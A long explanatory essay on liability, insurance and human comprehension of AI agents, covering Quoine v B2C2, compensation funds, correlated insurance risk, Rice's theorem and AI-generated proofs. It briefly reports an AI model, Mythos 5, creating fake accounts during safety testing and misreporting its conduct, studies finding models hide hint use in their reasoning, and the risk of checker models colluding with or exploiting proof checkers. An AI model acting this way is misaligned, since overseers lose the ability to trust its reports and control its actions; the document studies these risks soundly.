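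The firm that pays Marta can then seek compensation from the others under national law, though a small software company may have a contract that stops the product's maker from doing this. Agreements between the firms do not reduce what Marta receives. The lighting company has a defence if the fault lay in the robot's design or in the robot maker's instructions. If the robot's maker is outside the EU, Marta can also sue the importer. If she cannot identify any liable firm in the EU, she can ask the shop to name one or to name its own supplier, and can sue the shop if it does neither within a month.

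These rules suit a home with a known set of devices better than an open network. An agent that books travel may deal with thousands of other agents in a week, and its developer could not list them, let alone approve them. A court would have to decide which encounters were reasonably foreseeable, although strict liability was meant to make such questions less important. It might reasonably hold that a product built to deal with unknown agents should cope with those that malfunction or act harmfully. But if each product is as safe as people may expect and only the combination is dangerous, as with the two small fleets, perhaps neither is defective.

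### A price 250 times too high

Firms whose programs trade with one another can agree in advance by contract who will bear a loss. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns such a contract and a price that no human trader would have agreed to.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Its own program placed most of the orders that kept the market active, using prices from other exchanges. The trouble developed over six days in April 2017:

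- 13 April: Quoine changes some passwords but forgets to make matching changes to the program. It can no longer read outside prices and stops placing new orders for trades between bitcoin and ether, another cryptocurrency.
- 19 April: Few orders are left. The exchange's software calculates that two customers who have borrowed ether may be unable to repay it, and automatically buys ether for them at the best price available.
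- The best price comes from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program has too little market data and has fallen back on a price that its programmer wrote in for such a case, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate is about 0.04.

B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a contract term that made completed orders irreversible, and Quoine replied that the customers had bought by mistake.

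That defence depends largely on what the other side knew, and no human on either side knew about the trades until they were over. Four of the five judges therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he was trying to profit from that. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2, and had not foreseen this chain of events, so the trades were valid. The majority also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

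The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The programmer's e-mail to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, about a "major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of the answer.

Both firms' programs followed written rules and always gave the same output for the same input, which mattered to the majority's reasoning. If a program had instead learned its pricing rule, nobody would have written down a price of 10 bitcoin, and a court that asked about the programmer's purpose would often find none. A firm that understood its program less could therefore keep a windfall more easily. Under the majority's test, a firm would still lose the windfall if it noticed its agent exploiting other people's broken software and let it continue. Mance's test seems better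 suited to learning systems because it does not depend on what anyone was thinking when they wrote the code, but it would leave traders less certain that a surprising bargain would stand. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer with "a mind of its own".

The case is also evidence against Karnow's view. Several programs combined to produce a price that nobody intended for those trades, and the courts still traced it step by step back to a password. They could do this because the programs followed fixed rules and people could explain how they worked. The contract then settled who bore the loss, but Marta and the neighbour do not have contracts with all the firms whose systems hurt them.

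### Paying without finding the cause

Karnow proposed a Turing Registry, which would certify agents and pay for the damage they did. Developers would submit their agents to the Registry, which would assess how many settings each could work in, how much it decided by itself and how well it responded to remote instructions. More capable agents would cost more to insure. Airlines and hotels would refuse to deal with uncertified agents. If a certified agent scrambled an airline's database, or reserved five floors of a hotel at Christmas as a precaution, the Registry would pay regardless of fault or proximate cause.

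The Registry would still have to establish that a certified agent was in fact involved. That would be easier than deciding which of the two charging firms was responsible, because the Registry would collect premiums from both and could pay the neighbour in either case. But Karnow concedes that it might not cover people outside the network, such as residents who lose power when Alef diverts electricity. The premiums would also depend on forecasts of each agent's long-run risk, and testing can produce these only for behaviour that someone has thought to measure.

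David Vladeck proposed a simpler approach for driverless cars in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). If nobody can find out which part of a car failed, a court could treat the companies involved in making it as a common enterprise and hold them jointly liable. This is reasonable for a car, because its manufacturer chooses the suppliers and can agree with them how to share losses. The two charging firms had never heard of each other, so calling them a common enterprise would be a fiction.

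A compensation fund does not need any link between the firms. The United States has paid for vaccine injuries this way since 1988, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If ten million agents caused 100 injuries a year at $200,000 each, an annual levy of $2 per agent would cover them. Under the European Union's directive, governments may use such schemes, preferably without relying on public revenue, when victims of defective products go unpaid because nobody can be held liable or the liable firms are insolvent.

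A flat levy costs a careful developer as much as a careless one. The fund could charge more for types of agent that are often present when things go wrong. This would only require comparing the types over many fires, which is much easier than working out which agent caused a particular fire.

Compulsory insurance, which Britain has required for drivers since the 1930s, can also give developers some incentive to reduce risk, through the premiums they pay. But it works only if the victim knows whose insurer to approach and an insurer is willing to sell the policy.

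### Why shared failures are hard to insure

A short formula shows how much harder an insurer's losses are to predict when its customers' losses are linked, as they were for the million home robots that shared a bad update. Write σ for the spread of one policy's yearly loss (its standard deviation) and ρ for the correlation between any two policies, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The spread of the average loss over *n* policies is:

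σ × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × ρ)

As the insurer sells more policies, the spread of the average shrinks towards zero if ρ is 0, but never falls below σ × √ρ if ρ is positive. The table gives this spread as a percentage of one policy's spread.

| Policies | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 10% | 32% |

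Even a correlation as small as 0.01, the figure for those robots, can matter. Expected claims were €1 million a year whether the robots failed separately or shared the update, but the spread of the yearly total was about €316,000 in the first case and €32 million in the second.

An insurer with customers in ten industries may think its risks are varied when all ten depend on one AI model. It can cap what it pays, pass part of the risk to larger insurers or charge less to customers who use different models. It may need the state to help cover the very largest losses, as American insurers did for terrorism after 2001.

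### Exclusions and new policies

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover losses it causes. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's note for policyholders, discusses the exclusions that may end this silence and the patchy cover that results. In January 2026, American insurers gained new standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. That July, Jergler (2026) wrote in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk.

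*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most affected businesses had not checked their cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard, in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims.

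An exclusion also brings back the question of what caused a loss. Karnow pointed out in 1996 that insurers and customers argue over whether an excluded danger was the proximate cause. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new AI exclusions. Suppose a delivery driver follows a route that an AI system planned and hits a cyclist. The insurer may argue that the injury arose out of the use of AI, while the driver's employer may argue that it arose out of bad driving.

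Some firms are selling the cover that others are withdrawing. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, against losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, has raised $10 million. Harbor plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Monitoring may prevent many small losses, but $10 million would pay for only about 1% of the damage from the bad robot update. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to strengthen the American market for AI insurance.

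### Tags and logs

Insurers, funds and courts need a way to identify the agents involved. Karnow saw that labelling the agents would not be enough, because an agent can change, copy itself or send part of itself elsewhere. He proposed that every message carry an encrypted tag and that other systems reject any message without one, regardless of how the program that sent it had changed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, considers more recent measures, including agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

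The neighbour could use tags to identify which two firms to sue. To find out whether the fire would have happened without one of the agents, her expert would also need a log of what each agent measured and did, the version running, its memory that night and any random choices it made. The firms' clocks would have to agree, because two agents that react within milliseconds could otherwise each appear to have acted first.

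Full logs cost money to store and can reveal private facts, such as when each resident comes home. The duty to disclose evidence under the European Union's directive covers only what the defendant has at its disposal, so a charging firm that deletes its logs every week may have nothing to disclose. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but a program that charges cars may not count as one.

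## The argument that some future problems are beyond human comprehension

An expert with full logs from both charging firms could probably work out why the cable caught fire. Some writers argue that people could not understand certain problems even with a complete record, or could not understand them soon enough to act. If they are right, more testing and evidence would not always help.

People who call something "beyond comprehension" can mean quite different things:

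| What they mean | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody understands it yet | Why training on insecure code changes a model's other behaviour | Time and research |
| No single person understands all of it | The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills thousands of pages by many mathematicians | Specialists who can rely on one another |
| Nobody understands it in time | The 2010 crash, which lasted 36 minutes and took regulators almost five months to explain | Slower systems and automatic stops |
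| Nobody could ever understand it | No agreed example | Nothing |

Only the bottom row describes a limit of the human mind. Most of the evidence concerns failures to understand something in time, which can do just as much damage.

### Accidents that move faster than the operators

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room went out because the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument appeared to show too much water in the reactor, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak, and about half the core melted.

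The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Some systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Some are also tightly coupled, meaning one event quickly leads to the next, with little time to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody expected, and the operators will have to act before they can work out what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each is another part that can fail or mislead operators.

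Matthijs Maas applied the theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even AI systems with narrow tasks often run in opaque, tightly coupled networks and in competitive settings, so their failures can spread before anyone detects them. The 2010 crash fits this description well. Systems that learn from one another may be worse, because their behaviour can become chaotic.

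The best reply comes from organisations that would be expected to have many such accidents but did not. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a crowded, moving deck with few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and letting junior sailors halt operations. Scott Sagan was less convinced, and in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described a series of alarming near misses he had found in the records of America's nuclear forces, which also had an excellent reputation for safety.

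Three Mile Island is a doubtful example of an accident nobody could have understood. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, where the operators also misread the water level. An engineer at the company that made both reactors wrote a memo warning about the problem, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from the engineering field that studies such failures. In this field, safety is a property of the whole system of machines, people and institutions, so an undelivered warning counts as a fault that managers can correct.

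Perrow's theory is hard to test because it does not predict when an accident will happen, and nobody has a good measure of interactive complexity. It is convincing as a claim that people may not understand an accident quickly enough while it is happening, but they did later work out what had happened at Three Mile Island.

### Behaviour that people can know only by running the program

Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that their behaviour cannot be predicted with much less work than it takes to run them step by step.

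Two simple patterns illustrate the difference. Each starts with a row of squares that are all white except for one black square, and a rule determines each new row from the row above. Under the first rule, a square is black if exactly one of the two squares diagonally above it is black. This pattern has a shortcut. Comparing two binary numbers of about 20 digits shows whether a given square a million rows down is black. Under the second rule, a square is black if either the upper-left square is black or at least one of the squares directly above and to the upper right is black, but not both. The result looks random, and Wolfram argued that it has no shortcut.

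Irreducibility mainly concerns exact details, so a person may still know something useful about the whole, as engineers do about a gas whose molecules they cannot follow individually. The more rigorous argument comes from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no single program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

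The proof is short. Suppose the question is whether a program will ever delete a user's files.

1. Assume that somebody has written a checker that answers this correctly for every program.
2. Take any other program, P. Write a new program, Q, that first runs P in a sealed simulation where P can't touch anything. If P ever stops, Q deletes the user's files.
3. Q deletes the files exactly if P stops. The checker's answer about Q therefore reveals whether P stops.
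4. No program can find this out for every P. If one could, somebody could write a program that asks it about itself and then does the opposite. It would run forever on the answer "it stops" and stop on the answer "it runs forever", so the answer would be wrong either way.
5. The checker in step 1 therefore cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but a developer needs only one that works for the program she wants to sell. For example, a program with no access to any files cannot delete them. A checker that may answer "don't know" also avoids the contradiction, and the developer can refuse to release any program it does not clear. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 200,000 lines, for about 8,700 lines of code.

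Undecidability is also not the main reason neural networks are hard to check. A network that runs for a fixed number of steps always stops, so anyone could in principle test it on every input. But even an input of 300 yes-or-no values has more possible combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, which is too many to test. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, adds that people could always understand well-designed programs despite Rice's theorem, because people had planned how those programs would work. Nobody planned a neural network's calculations, so for the most part people can only study its inputs and outputs.

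A proof also needs an exact definition of harm, such as "deletes a file". "Misleads a patient" is too vague. Developers can often avoid both problems by verifying a small component outside the network. To make the home agent's stove safe at night, an engineer could prove that, whatever the network does, no current reaches the hotplate unless somebody has pressed the button.

### Predicting a more capable mind

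The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge found that he could not write convincingly about beings much cleverer than himself, because he would have to come up with their ideas himself. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) builds on this difficulty and claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if its final goals are known.

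*On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof that no person can accurately predict a superintelligent system's decisions. If someone could, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person.

That argument applies only to someone who predicts every decision by her own reasoning, in time to use the prediction. She could instead run a copy of the system and read off its next decision, which takes no cleverness. She could also predict many of its decisions but not all of them, just as a weak chess player who cannot match a champion knows that the champion will usually recapture after losing a queen. The same work concedes that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

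Unpredictability does not require superior intelligence. Foster and Young proved, in a paper listed in the survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), that in some games perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's aims cannot learn to predict each other. When one player acts on a prediction, that can change what the other does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses chess to show what remains predictable. Somebody who knew every move that a strong program was about to make could play as well as the program. She can't know that, but she can be almost certain that it will beat her. Chess ratings make this precise, since a player's expected score against an opponent rated *d* points higher is:

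1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A club player rated 1,500 who faces a program rated 3,500 should score about one point in 100,000 games. This figure is rough because programs and people rarely play each other for ratings. The result of such a game is far easier to predict than its twentieth move.

Predicting that a game-playing program will win depends on knowing that it is trying to win and has to obey the rules. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's testers knew that Mythos 5 was trying to complete its task, and could reasonably have predicted that it would try hard. They did not expect it to set up fake accounts, because they misjudged what it would treat as permitted. If a developer is wrong about the goal itself, greater ability makes the problem worse, because the system will probably achieve the goal it actually has. The most useful response is to restrict the actions available to the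 system, for instance by cutting off its internet connection, rather than guess which one it will choose.

### Questions that human minds may be closed to

A rat can learn many mazes, but apparently not one in which it has to turn left at every prime-numbered junction, because it has no concept of a prime number. The linguist Noam Chomsky uses this example to argue that human minds have limits too, since they evolved and there is no reason why evolution should have equipped one species to understand everything. He distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which may be beyond their abilities.

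Colin McGinn developed the idea in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is "cognitively closed" to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. McGinn thought that there is a natural explanation of how brains produce consciousness, but that people may be cognitively closed to it. By analogy, some future AI system might work on principles that no human could grasp.

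The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that any other computer can, and so can a person with enough time, pencil and paper. If understanding is a form of computation, people can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. They may be too slow or forgetful, but notebooks and machines can make up for that. On this view, the rat differs from people in kind because it cannot create explanations.

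Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A clerk could multiply two long numbers by following written instructions without knowing what multiplication is. Deutsch could answer that a list of steps is not an explanation, and that people can learn any real explanation. But this is close to assuming what he wants to prove.

McGinn has a different difficulty, which is that he has no clear example. Consciousness may just be something that nobody understands yet. People can also state the question, whereas the rat has no notion that there is a rule it has failed to find. This is weak evidence for Deutsch, since being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to understand the answer. Neither side has a decisive argument. For someone who has to decide about an AI system this year, it makes little difference whether an explanation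 is impossible for people to understand or would take them a thousand years to learn.

### Dangers that nobody has thought of

A scientist listing the threats to civilisation in 1900 would probably have left out nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, infers in *The Precipice* (2020) that today's lists are also incomplete. He estimates a chance of about one in 30 that an unforeseen man-made risk will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. His estimate is one in ten for AI that does not share human aims and one in 1,000 for nuclear war.

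It is hard to see how anyone could check Ord's estimate of one in 30. A forecaster who estimates the risk of nuclear war can ask how many weapons exist and how often their owners have come close to using them, but she has no such questions to ask about a danger she cannot identify. Ord accepts that his figures rest on judgement and could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

In more ordinary settings, a method that the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the Second World War can put a number on the unknown:

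chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all cases seen

People can sometimes estimate the chance of a new kind of failure before anyone has thought of it. For example, if a firm has recorded 1,000 failures of its home agents, and 40 kinds of failure have occurred only once, about 4% of its next failures should be of a kind it has never seen. This estimate assumes that future failures come from the same source as past ones. It does not show how bad the new kinds will be, and it is useless for catastrophes that happen at most once.

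People can also protect themselves against dangers they haven't imagined. Someone who backs up her files can recover them after a fire, a theft or a fault in an AI agent that no engineer has described. Ord's argument is probably more useful as a reason to take such precautions than as a source of an exact figure.

### Proofs that arrived before anyone understood them

Until 2026 most of this was speculation, because machines had produced few important results. Then AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems faster than mathematicians could follow.

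On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. She called part of its construction "alien craziness" and thought a more natural proof might exist.

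On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he had worked on with Claude, was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that the statement was the right one, that the code ran without errors, that it proved this statement and no other, and that several independently written checkers accepted it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

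A person who spent ten seconds on each line and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read the proof. She might finish it convinced that every step was valid and still be unable to state its main idea. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to be intelligible and shareable, so that mathematicians can grasp why the result holds. They are right that a computer check does not provide this, but "empty" goes too far, because the hypothesis is true and other mathematicians can safely build on it.

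The proof's length also made it look more mysterious than it was. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would take over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that he had deliberately let the code grow long. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, most of which Alpöge thought unnecessary.

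Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas. By 30 November, McBurnett could list several attempts to do this. A team at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, which the same imaginary reader could read in five months. A mathematician in Canada had directed AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Another had produced a 73-page account, with marks on the steps still taken on trust.

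The most complete example of people catching up comes from computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every point in a network, such as the least cable that would connect every house in a town. For decades nobody knew whether a program could always find one in time proportional to the size of the network without making random choices. Khanna, Putterman and Song published such a method on 23 November. They write that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). They then carefully verified, simplified and clarified the argument. At least one later paper, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), cites their work.

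### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good test of understanding because nobody could solve it without new insight. Others then studied and simplified that insight, and it was eventually taught to students. The signatories fear that producing answers ever faster will disrupt this process.

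Other mathematicians disagree about how much is at stake. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, replies that mathematicians have always differed, and that some value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that some human proofs already exceed what any one person can absorb, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. In the same piece, Levent Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become excellent at proving theorems but stay poor at explaining them.

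STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because authors can now produce papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* limits each author to five submissions, makes the papers public and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the speaker cannot be AI-generated, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The STOC list shows 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The same community therefore has about twice as much to read, though the increase does not measure how many authors understood their papers.

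### Does later simplification defeat the argument?

The spanning-tree paper and the shorter Riemann proof are evidence that the mathematics was not beyond people, even if the first versions made it seem so. Those versions were hard to follow largely because nobody had yet tidied them up, and human proofs often start out clumsy too. Each such success makes McGinn's kind of limit a little less plausible, at least in mathematics.

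This evidence is biased, though, because people tend to simplify the easiest results first. A result that nobody could ever simplify would look for years just like one that nobody had simplified yet. A short account may also leave out the part that is hard to grasp. The 73-page version takes some steps on trust, and the hard part may lie in those steps.

Simplifying results does not give people enough time to absorb them all. At one result a day, mathematicians worldwide would have needed about a year to digest OpenAI's October release alone. Within seven weeks the companies had added the Riemann hypothesis and several other major results. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, thinks that understanding the solutions could take years. A backlog grows whenever results arrive faster than people absorb them, even if each result is understandable.

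A backlog of theorems that people don't yet understand is fairly harmless because a proof stays the same while they study it, but an AI system in use keeps acting and may go through several new versions before anyone has explained the first. Mathematicians can also use Lean, a program that checks proofs, to rely safely on results they don't understand. There is no comparable check that a home agent will behave well, partly because nobody can write down exactly what behaving well means.

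### Looking inside the model, or asking for an explanation

Interpretability researchers, who study the activity inside models, have had some success. Vetter and colleagues, for example, found patterns linked to deception and could restore a misaligned model's behaviour by adjusting them.

The method does not yet explain most of what a model does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one model reached its answers. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they saw only part of the calculation. Anthropic wrote at the time that a person needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Newer tools may be faster, but researchers can still examine only a tiny sample of a model's answers by hand.

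Asking a model to explain itself is quicker, but the same research found that the explanation can be inaccurate. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another calculated that the last digit had to be 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned this explanation from human texts, although it had learned to do addition in some other way.

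*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured a similar gap. Researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are old now, but Mythos 5's answers about the software maintainer in July 2026 also poorly reflected its conduct.

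Explanations of other things are more promising, because people can check them. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra to state clearly what one part of the Unique Games proof achieved, and it assembled a statement from claims scattered through the paper. An expert can compare such a statement with the proof. McBurnett reports that Tao nevertheless calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, proposes that universities reward a good "motivated explanation" as they have rewarded proofs.

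### What to do if some version holds

The possibility that people may face dangers they can't understand or haven't imagined is a reason for caution, but caution does not always mean avoiding a technology. A hospital that rejects a diagnostic system because nobody understands it will keep missing the tumours the system would have found. Ord's argument has the same difficulty, because an unforeseen danger could come from using a technology or from lacking it when something else goes wrong. Caution is a better guide when the possible harm is very large or permanent and the benefit can wait.

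Reversibility requires less foresight. A developer can keep old versions, limit what an agent may do without approval, and leave enough slack between connected systems for people to intervene. These measures directly address Perrow's problem. They work even if nobody understands the fault, but somebody has to notice that something is wrong, and some acts cannot be undone. For example, Aaronson expects AI to discover algorithms that break encryption now in use, and nobody could withdraw such an algorithm once it was public.

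In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the existential risk from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that mathematicians can see, without relying on AI companies, that the speed of development is very worrying. Slower deployment is a sensible remedy for problems that people don't understand yet or can't understand in time, but no delay would be long enough for a problem beyond human comprehension. Delay also postpones benefits, and a firm or country that waits alone may fall behind one that does not. It achieves little unless researchers have access to the system and use the extra time to study it.

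The remaining option, and perhaps the only one that can keep pace, is to use AI to understand AI. A recent example from mathematics is encouraging. When Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page human proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge's, about 90 people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

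That check worked because Lean, rather than the agents, determined whether each step was valid. Even Lean has had bugs that let it accept proofs of false statements, and Aaronson warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs. Most other work has no comparable proof checker. A model used as the checker instead may share the blind spots of the model it checks, especially if both learned from similar data, or may cooperate with it.

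A developer can measure part of this risk by planting, say, 50 known faults in a system and counting how many the checking model finds. If it finds 45, she has some reason to trust it to find other faults of those kinds. She learns much less about its ability to find faults that she could not have recognised or planted herself.
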